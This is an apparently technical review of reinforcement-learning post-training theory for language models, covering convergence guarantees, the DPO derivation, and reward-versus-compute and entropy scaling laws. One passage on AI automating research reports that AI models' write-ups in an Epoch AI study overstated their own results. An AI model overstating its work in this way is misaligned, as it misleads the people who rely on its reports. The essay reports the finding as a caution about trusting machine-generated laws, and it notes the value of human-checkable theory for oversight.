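Mei and colleagues study a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable score for every possible answer. They also assume that each update uses the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. If there are $K$ possible answers with rewards between 0 and 1, and all start out equally likely, then after $t$ updates

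$$\text{best reward} - \text{average reward} \;\le\; \frac{5K^2}{t}$$

The shortfall can be at most 1. For a single choice among 100,000 tokens, the right-hand side falls below 1 only after fifty billion updates, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

The bound from any other starting point is $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best answer's lowest probability during training. Nobody knows $c$ in advance, and it can be tiny. Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.70 and 0.28. One exact gradient step of size 1 changes these to about 0.019, 0.76 and 0.22. The average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.72, but the best answer becomes less likely, because each score moves in proportion to its answer's current probability and the second-best answer starts with a much higher one.

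*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse and constructs a severe example, with one prompt and a base model that gives a best answer at least one time in six. Sampling a few dozen answers and keeping the best would solve the problem. REINFORCE, even with exact gradients, first makes the best answer extremely unlikely, and then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is too weak to stop the collapse.

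Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong and regularly reset the reference to the latest policy. If every round reached its exact KL-regularised optimum, the shortfall after $t$ rounds would be at most

$$\frac{\log C}{\eta\, t}$$

where $C$ is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best answer, and $\eta$ is $1/\beta$, the inverse of the price of drift. With $C = 6$ and $\eta = 1$, 18 rounds are enough to get within 0.1. Huang and colleagues then prove that stylised PPO and GRPO with such resets need a number of samples and steps that grows only polynomially. This is a real advance, and it gives a reason for the resets that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero nearly two years earlier.

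*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, February 2026) proves less. It bounds the size of the gradient, which shows that training settles down, but not that it settles on a good policy. In the example with three answers, the gradient also nearly vanishes once the second-best answer has almost all the probability. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) makes the same criticism of most earlier guarantees for post-training.

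| Assumption | Who makes it | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Mei and colleagues throughout; Huang and colleagues for the collapse result | Estimates from hundreds or thousands of sampled answers |
| A separate score for each answer | Mei and colleagues | One network that shares its parameters across all answers |
| Scores and rewards that are linear in fixed features | Huang and colleagues, for the positive results | Features that change during training, and rewards from a checker or another network |
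| A fresh batch from the current policy in each round | Döring and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Samples several versions old, sometimes from several policies within one answer |
| The same clipping rule whether the advantage is positive or negative | Döring and colleagues | Separate upper and lower limits, capped ratios, discarded tokens |
| Gradients of log-probability below a fixed bound | Döring and colleagues | No such bound for a deep network over all parameter values |
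| Identical probabilities in sampling and training | All three | Two programs that disagree slightly |

Some assumptions do hold. A checker that awards 0 or 1 gives bounded rewards, and a length limit makes the number of possible answers finite.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the mismatch in the last row against a system that had none, and found that the mismatch alone could destabilise training in a wide range of setups. The system in *Avalon-M1* (2026) merges the two programs, using one engine and one set of weights for both jobs, but a small mismatch remains because different kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, compute the same function in different ways.

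Engineers correct for the gap with the ratio of the two probabilities. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the usual token-by-token version corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. A full correction would also multiply by the ratios of all the earlier tokens. If 10,000 ratios are each 0.1% too high, their product is too high by a factor of about 22,000. Random errors would mostly cancel, but because of the worst cases, engineers prefer a slightly wrong correction to an exact one that can become extremely large.

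A run that breaks these assumptions may still go well, but it has no guarantee. So the second premise is right about convergence guarantees. They come after the methods, and none could give an engineer a usable estimate of how many steps a run needs.

### Formal results that outlive the recipes

But convergence guarantees are only one kind of theory, and much of the change in methods is superficial. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and their descendants all maximise the expected reward of a sampled answer. Pan's data also support this. Among the 2025 methods that reached a framework, 29% changed only a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss, compared with 9% of the methods that did not reach one.

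The policy gradient theorem has survived all of these changes. For a prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over answers, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The last step uses only the rule $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns a sum over too many answers to list into an average that a computer can estimate by sampling. The proof works for any policy that is differentiable in its parameters, from a table to a network with a trillion weights.

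Probabilities add up to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero, and subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, nearly meets this condition. It includes the answer's own reward, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, a reduction of about 6% for groups of 16. The result does not cover dividing by the group's standard deviation. An engineer can learn this from a few lines of algebra, without running an experiment.

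DPO is a stronger example, because a derivation produced the method. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, started from the KL-regularised optimum, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption behind reward models. It takes the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ to be

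$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the unknown $\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Replacing the optimal policy with the one in training, and making the observed preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

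There is no longer a reward model, or any need to sample answers during training. At the start the two policies are equal, so the predicted preference is 50%. To predict 75% with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to raise the odds of the better answer against the worse one by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Spread over 500 tokens, that is only about 2% per token.

This algebra changed practice within about a year. Lambert and Timbers recount that Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 with six rounds of filtering, imitation and DPO, and no online reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the same year, put DPO before RLVR, and Olmo 3 still did so in December 2025. Theory also influenced PPO, although researchers disagree about how much. Huang and colleagues write that TRPO and PPO drew directly on earlier guarantees, while Döring and colleagues call the link between PPO and TRPO "rather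 heuristic".

The old algebra also covers part of the newest recipe, multi-teacher distillation. In the final stage, the student has no explicit reward and minimises its KL divergence from a teacher $\pi_T$. By the same identity, this is equivalent to KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the reward $\beta \log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so somebody who knows the identity already understands part of the new method.

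The second premise therefore needs narrowing. The results that last are mostly identities, which assume little and describe only a gradient or an optimum. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of the next step under exact sampling, and DPO's derivation gives the target but not how close a finite run will come to it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls the classic textbooks "necessary and not sufficient" and describes a training run that failed while eight good sources were open in other tabs. To predict the outcome of a particular run, an engineer still needs either a guarantee with realistic assumptions or a measured law.

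### When AI writes the proofs

The premise that proofs take longer is harder to defend now that people no longer write all of them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). At that speed, the first guarantees for GRPO might have followed the method within weeks instead of almost three years.

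Defenders of measured laws can reply that the slow step is choosing assumptions that match practice. The OpenAI release is consistent with this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), wrote that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so someone had already stated what to prove. No such standard list exists for asynchronous GRPO with mismatched kernels. A proof checker can't help choose the assumptions, since it confirms only that a conclusion follows from them.

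But the reply is only partly right, because theorists often choose assumptions they know are unrealistic. Mei and colleagues describe the tabular setting as "clearly limiting" and use it because it had given the cleanest results. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses two simplified algorithms because the real one, a few steps of an optimiser called AdamW, is hard to analyse directly. In cases like these, theorists made the assumption because the proof was hard without it, so a machine that can find harder proofs could let them drop some of these simplifications.

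Other assumptions are about facts that depend on the particular system, such as how outdated the samples are, how far two programs disagree, and whether rewards are roughly linear in a model's features. Only measurement can settle these. Faster proving also doesn't make worst-case results less pessimistic. REINFORCE can need exponentially many steps in the worst case, but R1-Zero still improved greatly with a relative of REINFORCE. Researchers have to examine real runs to know whether they come anywhere near the worst case.

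AI speeds up experiments too, though it is unclear by how much. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. Fitting a law is probably easier than inventing a method, because a person can specify in advance what to vary and record.

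The write-ups in Epoch AI's study also overstated the models' results, and overstatement is harder to catch in a fitted law than in a proof. Lean, the proof checker, rejects a bad proof automatically, but a bad fitted law can look fine until someone pays for the run that contradicts it. Cheap automated experiments would therefore produce many more candidate laws without making them much easier to trust.

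If AI systems become good at both jobs, people might not need to do either. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to work with AI, and they give two other answers to the objection that AI will understand itself first. They say theory is already useful, so work on it brings benefits soon. They also say people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, unless they trust those systems to police themselves.

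Simon and colleagues wrote this in April 2026. Their expectation of joint work has become outdated fastest, since by October a model was producing publishable proofs from single prompts. The argument about oversight does not depend on who finds the theory. It also gives simple laws an advantage unrelated to speed, because an overseer can check a curve with three or four parameters against new runs without following a long machine-written proof.

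## Predicting reward from training compute

Engineers want a simple curve of reward against training compute mainly for planning, since it could help them estimate how much another month of training would raise the reward. Khatri and colleagues proposed one in October 2025, in the study that produced the ScaleRL recipe. Other groups have since reused the curve, replaced it with a simpler one, or tried to derive it.

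### The ScaleRL curve

The law relates reward to compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $C$ is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour).
- $R(C)$ is the average reward on held-out problems, here the share of correct answers.
- $R_0$ is the reward before training starts.
- $A$ is the asymptote, or ceiling, which lies between 0 and 1.
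- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the reward rises around that point.

The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Doubling compute from $C_{\text{mid}}$ takes a run from half of its total gain to two thirds if $B = 1$, and to four fifths if $B = 2$. The constants are specific to one combination of model, training recipe and dataset.

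Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on the 1,000 held-out mathematics problems every 100 training steps. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the data, out of the fits because reward rises differently during that period and unstable recipes often stall early. To fit a curve, they tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 values of $C_{\text{mid}}$, found the best $B$ for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. For the largest run, they fitted three constants to about 75 measurements.

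For that run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of data, which gave $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} \approx 10{,}900$. They then trained to 100,000 hours, and the new measurements lay close to the curve. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours was also close to the measurements at 45,000.

These were real forecasts, but the test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted curve, the 8B run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. Even if the reward had started from zero, the predicted rise would be only about 0.03, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly as accurate. For comparison, three identical ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015 either way, so the researchers allow a margin of 0.02 on any ceiling.

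The test did count against the power law that pretraining studies usually fit, which here would be $R = A - D/C^B$. Fitted to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, and starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered it to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become the same at high compute, so the difference comes from the early data. As $C$ shrinks, the power law falls without limit, while the sigmoid flattens out at $R_0$.

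### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues compared recipes by starting from a baseline close to GRPO and changing one choice at a time, mostly in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then tested further changes on the finished recipe.

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the final layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling |
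| Room for 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | Ceiling rises from 0.610 to 0.645, but $C_{\text{mid}}$ more than quadruples |
| Larger batch | Ceiling rises from 0.610 to 0.645, but $C_{\text{mid}}$ more than quadruples |
| Generating answers continuously instead of in alternating phases | Mainly faster progress |
| How to average the loss and normalise advantages; penalties for long answers | Mainly small changes in efficiency |

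Comparing batch sizes at a single budget can mislead. On the fitted curves, the smaller-batch run has made 93% of its gain by 10,000 hours, and the larger-batch run only 46%. The larger-batch run eventually overtakes it, at between about 38,000 and 57,000 hours if both start from the same reward between 0 and 0.3. An engineer who stopped both runs at 10,000 hours would choose the smaller batch, even though the larger one reaches a higher reward in a long run.

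The two largest effects depended on the rest of the recipe. In a second round of experiments, Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 hours. The ceilings all agreed to within the 0.02 margin, even for the versions without 32-bit precision or with the DAPO loss. Going back to DAPO mostly slowed training, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. So 32-bit precision adds 0.09 to the ceiling of one recipe and almost nothing to that of another. This is Cartwright's problem of combined causes, and because of it, adding up the effects in the table can't predict how a new recipe will perform.

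Some of the ceilings are also for runs that could never have reached them. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than 10% of its answers hit the length limit. The ceiling for such a recipe extrapolates its curve past the point where training breaks down, but it can still summarise how quickly the reward was flattening.

Other researchers have nevertheless built on the fitted ceiling. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "plasticity" as its ceiling under unlimited reinforcement learning minus its score after supervised fine-tuning. It reports that supervised fine-tuning alone reached 76.9 points on a set of mathematics benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning alone had a ceiling of 74.3. Because the ceiling is extrapolated to infinite compute, the comparison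 holds only if the extrapolation is accurate to within about 2.6 points.

### A power law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had published a different formula a month before ScaleRL. They wanted to predict large models from small ones, so they trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure is the test loss $L$, the share of held-out problems a model gets wrong. For a model with $N$ parameters,

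$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The learning efficiency $k$ measures how fast errors disappear as compute grows. If $k = 0.1$, doubling the compute removes about 7% of the remaining errors. Efficiency grows with model size but levels off at $K_{\max}$. A model with $N_0$ parameters reaches half of $K_{\max}$, and one with $3N_0$ parameters reaches three quarters. In the experiments, the gains shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters.

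Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the efficiency of the 72-billion model. The prediction agreed closely with the measured value. They also predicted the later part of single runs from the early part. The same formula, with new constants, fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all these cases $R^2$, the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, was above 0.99. The law therefore has some support for predicting across model sizes, which ScaleRL's law was not designed to do because it needs a separate fit for each model.

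The two laws' long-run predictions contradict each other. In Tan's formula, the test loss keeps falling towards zero, so every model would eventually solve every problem. This amounts to fixing the ceiling at 1, the value Khatri and colleagues also got from a power law and rejected. The best Qwen model in Tan's experiments solved about 59% of the held-out problems and the best Llama model about 50%, which is too far from 100% to show which law is right. A fit above 0.99 is evidently not enough to choose between them.

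### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a run follows the ScaleRL law exactly, with $R_0 = 0.20$, $A = 0.61$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 4{,}000$ GPU-hours, and an engineer measures the reward at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 hours. Each doubling of compute adds 0.068 to the reward, so a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits all three points exactly. Another sigmoid with the same $R_0$, but with $A = 0.80$, $B = 0.75$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 9{,}900$, comes within about 0.003 of each point.

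| GPU-hours | True curve, ceiling 0.61 | Sigmoid with ceiling 0.80 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.337 |
| 4,000 | 0.405 | 0.402 | 0.405 |
| 8,000 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.473 |
| 16,000 | 0.528 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| 32,000 | 0.564 | 0.624 | 0.610 |
| 128,000 | 0.598 | 0.723 | 0.747 |

Differences this small are within the sampling noise, so the engineer cannot tell the three curves apart at 8,000 hours. At 128,000 hours the line predicts about 0.75, but the true reward is 0.60. At about 1.7 million hours the line would pass 1, the maximum possible reward.

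The slope of the sigmoid explains why this happens. Let $q$ be the fraction of the total gain that the run has made so far. Then

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = (A - R_0)\,B\,q\,(1-q)$$

Near the midpoint, $q(1-q)$ stays close to its maximum of ¼, so the curve is almost straight. Data from there mainly determine the product $(A - R_0)\,B$, which is 0.41 for the true curve and 0.45 for the rival curve. A higher ceiling with a smaller $B$ therefore gives nearly the same line. The two curves can be told apart only once they bend, and by then the run has achieved much of its gain.

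Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable if the data cannot determine it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that the ceiling of an S-shaped curve is generally unidentifiable from data before the midpoint. Three exact measurements would determine the ceiling if the process followed a logistic curve perfectly, but there is usually no reason to think it does. The paper constructs curves that agree up to the midpoint and then level off at different heights. More data from before the midpoint cannot distinguish these curves, however precise it is.

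The same problem affects pretraining laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a power law with a saturation level to a single set of training losses. Allowing a higher saturation level moved the fitted exponent from about 0.05 to about 0.08. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) adds that when several sets of constants match the data equally well, the optimiser used for fitting determines which set is returned. A reader who sees one saturation level in a table can't tell that the software could just as well have returned another.

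Researchers often defend a fit by dropping some data and fitting again. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which uses the ScaleRL sigmoid for a system that proves theorems, reports that the ceiling varied by 1.1% when random halves of the data were removed. This is a good check against noise but a weak test of the formula, since a wrong formula can give the same wrong ceiling every time. Removing the last part of the run is more informative because the fit then has to extrapolate. The fits in that study also stayed stable without the final 30%.

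### Doing without the ceiling

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, dropped the ceiling for this reason. To study how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning, they had to train many models through both stages. This would have been too expensive with language, so they used chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then on synthetic examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and finally with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was right.

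Most of these runs ended long before the reward levelled off, and the researchers found the ceiling "weakly identified". They replaced the sigmoid with its tangent at a reference compute $C_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + S\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

In this log-linear law, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount $S$ to the reward. The other fitted constant, $R_{\text{ref}}$, is the reward at a stated amount of compute, so both constants have a meaning within the measured range.

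Shen and colleagues then tried to predict both constants from pretraining. Across 36 runs with four model sizes, models with lower pretraining loss almost always had a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$. At the largest reference compute, the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.99. The slope $S$ rose with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and somewhat with model size. Combining the two relations gives a law that predicts the result of reinforcement learning before it starts.

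The researchers tested this law by leaving out each run in turn and predicting it from the others. When they knew only the model's size and its amount of pretraining data, the typical error was about 0.019 in reward. Measuring the pretraining loss as well reduced it to 0.010. Predicting the largest model from the three smaller sizes was harder, with an error of 0.048. The law also predicts the level of a run better than its shape. With only size and data known, a flat line at a typical run's average reward fit the run better than the predicted curve did. The researchers point out that many runs were nearly flat, which makes the average hard to beat, but an engineer deciding whether to continue a run needs to predict its shape.

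Slopes are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on the stage of the run. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models soon scored close to full marks, so their slopes were small even though the models were better. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted their law only to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and they call it a local trend. They could estimate ceilings only for the 20-million-parameter models, whose runs leveled off. Those ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with lower pretraining loss again had higher ceilings. Estimating ceilings for larger models would have required roughly ten times more reinforcement learning per run.

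The pattern also appeared in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, which the researchers trained from checkpoints with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. If it holds more widely, it connects reinforcement learning, where methods change fast, to pretraining, where the laws are better established. It is also relevant to how compute should be divided between the two stages. For the smallest chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

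Meta's April 2026 product announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark*, also describes log-linear growth in Pass@1 and Pass@16 with the number of reinforcement-learning steps, on problems the model trained on. On held-out problems, Meta reports smooth improvement but does not call it log-linear. The announcement gives no coefficients or forecasts, so it shows that the trend occurs in a large system but does not test it as a law.

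### A model that leads to both curves

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer an explanation for both the sigmoid and the straight line. To see how a model's methods change, they first took 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base, took 16 more per question after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and had another language model classify the method in every answer. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training mostly concentrated the model on fewer methods, though 12.7% of the later answers used one that had not appeared among the base model's 16 answers.

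This suggested treating an answer as two choices, a strategy $z$ and then the answer $y$ that carries it out:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\;\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

For each prompt, only some strategies can work, and these are called valid. To derive a scaling law, Cheng and colleagues simplify heavily. They assume that there is one training prompt, that the policy has stopped getting better at carrying out strategies, that valid strategies are as likely as one another, as are invalid ones, and that the KL penalty is close to zero. Under these assumptions, reward rises only because the total probability of the valid strategies, $u$, rises.

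Two effects set its speed. The gradient widens the gap between the scores of valid and invalid strategies at a rate proportional to $u(1-u)$. Turning scores into probabilities brings in the same factor again, so

$$\frac{du}{dC} \;\propto\; u^2(1-u)^2$$

Reward follows an S-shaped curve as training compute increases. Learning is slow at first because valid strategies are rare and few samples succeed. It speeds up as valid strategies become common, then slows again when there are few failures left to learn from.

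It is not exactly the ScaleRL curve, because $B$ is constant in the ScaleRL law, while the value of $B$ that matches this model's curve changes during training. If $u$ starts at 0.1, the matching value is about 2.0 when $u$ reaches 0.3, 3.5 at 0.7, and 1.2 at 0.99. A sigmoid fitted in the middle of such a run would approach its ceiling too quickly.

Cheng and colleagues prove that both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate the model's reward over a limited stretch of training. If $u$ goes from $a$ to $b$ during that stretch, the error shrinks at least as fast as $(b-a)^2$, so halving the stretch cuts the bound to about a quarter. The size of the error in practice is less clear. The main text gives bounds below 1% for stretches of up to 0.30, but an appendix example that is also 0.30 long, from 0.65 to 0.95, has bounds of 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line.

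The theorems explain why both formulas fit so well, but they give no reason to trust either one far outside the data. Under the proofs, the fitted $A$ can differ from the reward that training eventually reaches. The assumptions are also far from practice, since they include a single training prompt and features that are fixed rather than learned by the network.

In the model, training on one prompt also changes which strategies are chosen on similar prompts, which helps if the favoured strategies are valid there and hurts if they are not. Average reward can therefore rise while coverage falls. After training on mathematics, Qwen's Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, while its Pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, both rose. Each change in Pass@1024 amounted to two questions out of thirty, so it may be due to chance, but a Pass@1 curve still cannot replace a Pass@N curve.

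### Which curve predicted better

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the two formulas could predict performance later in training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming, and fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of each run. They then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute. They measured performance on five public benchmarks in mathematics, programming and planning, whereas Khatri's and Tan's groups had used held-out problems similar to the training ones.

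Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the sigmoid were often nearly indistinguishable. Both had an $R^2$ above 0.99 for the average score and between about 0.85 and 0.99 on single benchmarks. After that, the line's predictions were closer for the run on mathematics alone. The run that included programming began to level off, and the line's predictions were too high. The sigmoid did better in that run on the mathematics and planning benchmarks and on the average. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable in both runs, but those for programming and planning were less reliable. Single benchmarks were noisier than their average.

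The two runs shared a base model, an algorithm and most of their data, yet a different formula worked best for each. An engineer could not have known from the first 200 steps which one to choose.

The fitted ceilings were less reliable than the forecasts. The researchers fitted every sigmoid twice, once with compute in GPU-hours and once in training steps, and a real ceiling should be the same in both fits.

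| Training data | Benchmark | Ceiling from GPU-hours | Ceiling from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench (planning) | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.485 | 0.380 |

The agreement at 1.000 is an artefact of the fitting procedure, which did not allow higher values. The fit in steps puts the midpoint of that curve at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times further than the data went. In the last row, changing the unit moved the ceiling by more than ten points. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that their fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits, and that longer forecasts need separate tests.

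### Using an early fit

The evidence best supports short forecasts for an unchanged recipe. If a run is stable and the problems resemble the training problems, a curve fitted to the first half has usually predicted the second half well, which can be enough to decide whether to continue. For example, at 50,000 hours, the curve for the largest ScaleRL run predicted that another 50,000 would add at most about 0.03. Few tests on language models go much beyond a doubling of compute. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports good forecasts over a hundredfold range, but for an Elo rating, which has no ceiling to estimate.

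An engineer can find out how much the choice of formula matters by fitting several and comparing their predictions at the planned budget. In the invented example, the three curves differ by at most 0.025 at 16,000 hours, so a decision about that budget rarely depends on which is right. At 128,000 hours they differ by 0.15. A plan that makes sense under only one of the curves depends on that formula being right, which only a longer run can test.

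Ranking recipes by their ceilings requires more evidence. The reward curves have to bend visibly, the ceilings should differ by more than the 0.02 difference seen between identical runs, and the ranking should stay the same when the unit is changed and when the last part of the data is removed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* treats fitted curves as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement, which seems right for ceilings in general.

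Many practical questions do not involve a ceiling. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed amount of sampling among the number of problems in a batch, the number of answers to each, and the number of updates. It finds that the best number of answers per problem rises with the budget and then levels off, across several base models and datasets. Khatri and colleagues saw little difference between 8 and 32 answers per problem when they kept the total batch the same, though they thought a difference might appear with larger batches. Experiments at the budgets in question can settle such a disagreement without assumptions about infinite compute.

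These smooth curves cannot predict a breakdown. When Khatri and colleagues trained with a recipe close to DeepSeek's GRPO, the run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the reward fell away from the curve. The share of answers cut off at the length limit was a useful warning sign. At their usual batch size, training typically became unstable once that share reached 10 to 15%. With ScaleRL on the same model, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of the run.

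## Predicting reward from the model's entropy, and how the rule failed

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) proposed a law that relates reward to policy entropy. Entropy cannot go below zero and often gets close to it early in training, so a real run can nearly reach the law's ceiling on reward. By contrast, the ceiling on a curve of reward against compute lies at infinite compute, where nobody can check it. By November, another group had kept entropy near its starting level and found that accuracy still rose.

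### The law and its fit

The law has two constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is accuracy on held-out problems and $H$ is policy entropy on the training prompts. $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between. It is 2 for an even choice between two tokens. At zero entropy it is 1, so the highest reward the law predicts is $b - a$.

An invented model with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ has a reward of about 0.26 at $H = 1$, 0.58 at $H = 0.1$ and 0.60 at $H = 0$. Once entropy has fallen to 0.1, the run has made 94% of its possible gain, and more training can add only 0.02.

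Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They did not use an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every experiment, entropy dropped steeply and then kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

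With only two constants, the curve closely followed more than 200 measurements. The researchers also fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the reward over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. But the law doesn't include time or compute, so it gives the reward for a given entropy but not the step at which a run will reach that entropy.

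Replacing the GRPO algorithm with RLOO or PRIME did not change the curve for Qwen2.5-7B, but changing the training data did. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues concluded that a model trades entropy for reward, and that its maximum reward is fixed once the model and data are chosen. They limited the law to runs without entropy control and did not call it universal, because other groups had seen different entropy patterns with other models or with answers sampled from another policy.

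The ceiling is easier to estimate here than on a compute curve. If the invented model's data run from $H = 0.3$ down to 0.1, a straight line through the two ends gives a ceiling of 0.603, and the exponential gives 0.600. But because the two estimates are so close, low-entropy data can hardly confirm the exponential form.

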